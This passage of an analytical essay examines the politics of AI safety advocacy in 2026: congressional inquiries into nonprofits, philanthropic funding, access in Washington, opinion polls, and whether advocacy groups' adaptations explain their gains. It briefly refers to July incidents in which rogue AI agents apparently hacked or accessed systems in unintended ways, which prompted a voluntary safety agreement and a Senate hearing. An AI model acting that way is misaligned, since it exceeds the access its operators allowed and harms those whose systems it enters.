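- In June three Republican chairmen asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for evidence of foreign campaigns against American data centres, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries’ Efforts*.
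- On 22 September, a week after the Pentagon's slogan, two other Republican chairmen asked the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to look into nonprofits tied to Neville Roy Singham, a billionaire based in Shanghai. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) adds that three of the groups had received subpoenas in July after refusing to hand over documents.
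- Treasury officials were reportedly drafting a plan that could end the tax exemption of left-wing nonprofits, including George Soros's Open Society Foundations. Common Dreams' *'Tomorrow, It Could Be Any of Us'* covers the inquiry that two Democratic senators opened into it. They pointed out that federal law forbids senior officials to ask the IRS to investigate a particular taxpayer.

Safety-aligned funders still had reason to worry. The September letter raised the question of whether donor-advised funds had concealed foreign-directed money, and a committee with that interest could easily turn to an Estonian donor such as Tallinn. Open Philanthropy's new name may have helped, since people used to confuse the organization with George Soros's Open Society Foundations, and being associated with Soros was a liability in 2026.

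Open Philanthropy probably got more legal protection from becoming a limited liability company, which it did years before the backlash. It had no charitable status for the IRS to revoke, although the foundations behind it and most of its grantees did.

Funding seems to have continued too. Shortly before the attacks, Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. This was a forecast made before the attacks, so we cannot tell from it whether any donor left afterwards. Semafor also called Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives. If so, new donors were making it less dependent on Moskovitz but tying it more closely to Anthropic, the company that Trump's allies attacked.

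Congress has been less of a threat since the November election, because Democrats will control both chambers, and the power to subpoena, from 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers say they will investigate. Its entries for the last week of November concern Google, Nvidia and companies that sell surveillance technology to the Department of Homeland Security. Trump will still control the Treasury and the IRS.

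### Influence in Washington

Amodei had little access to the White House even before the attacks began. Months earlier, officials had advised against a meeting with the president because, as one of them told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird". Yet at the end of September, two weeks after calling AI danger a hoax, Trump signed a voluntary safety agreement with six technology executives. Reuters reports that the companies promised to work with independent auditors and to ensure their AI tools did not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Safety groups had been asking for auditors for years, but the wording about hacking suggests that the July incidents were the immediate cause.

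Congress became much more interested in AI risk. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used to struggle for lawmakers' attention. In a magazine interview quoted by Zvi, he said that he went to Washington that September to see one representative and about six came through, "frantically asking a bunch of questions" such as how much time was left. A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on rogue AI. Its witnesses included METR's president and Kokotajlo, whom The Stanford Review had placed in the effective altruist network. The invitations show that being linked to that network by a critic had not disqualified the witnesses. One sympathetic, enthusiastic observer thought that the senators of both parties understood the subject well and all wanted new legislation, but that is one person's impression of one subcommittee.

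Opinion polls also favoured the safety groups:

| Pollster | Date | Question, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | Published March 2026 | Should AI development slow down? | 66% agreed |
| Politico | Reported 23 September 2026 | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 63% said at least moderate |
| David Shor | Autumn 2026 | How likely is it that AI could threaten humanity's survival? | 64% said very or somewhat likely |
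| David Shor | Autumn 2026 | How likely is AI to cause widespread job loss in five to ten years? | 80% said very or somewhat likely |

The questions here are paraphrased because Singer, Forlini and Zvi, who report the results, do not give the pollsters' full wording. They also do not give the dates of the interviews. The wording matters because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might agree that AI "could" threaten humanity without calling the risk moderate. The polls therefore cannot be combined to show a trend. Forlini writes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration's campaign began, but a single poll cannot establish that.

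Shor, a Democratic data analyst, found that AI had gained as much importance to voters in one week as in the previous year. It still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after hearing about the risk from China. The attacks on effective altruism had evidently not persuaded most voters that the danger was a hoax.

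### Why the adaptations cannot take the credit

The July incidents and Coxon's resignation helped every safety group, whether or not it had changed its name, donors or allies. Suppose a group with new conservative allies met two Republican offices in June and ten in September. If a group without such allies had the same increase, the first group's increase would not show that its allies helped. To find out whether they did, someone would have to count meetings for both kinds of group before and after July. Nobody has published such a count, and members of Congress do not have to make their calendars public.

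Little in the recorded cases suggests that adapting helped. Soares's message was one of the least softened of any advocate's, and lawmakers lined up to see him. According to Zvi, Soares's book persuaded Representative Greg Casar, who led the August letter and agreed to sponsor a House bill to ban superintelligent AI. Senators invited METR because it had investigated the attack they were asking about.

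Polling has the same problem. Two-thirds of Americans already wanted AI to slow down in March, before the incidents and the administration's campaign, so neither can explain that figure. The midterm results are even harder to interpret, because the whole country swung towards the Democrats. A Democratic Congress may listen more to safety advocates, but it would probably have done so even if Open Philanthropy had kept its name.

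The state laws are the clearest exception. The governors of California, New York and Illinois had signed them before OpenAI disclosed the first incident, so advocates' influence in those states did not depend on the incidents with rogue agents. But the move to the states was not mainly a response to the backlash.
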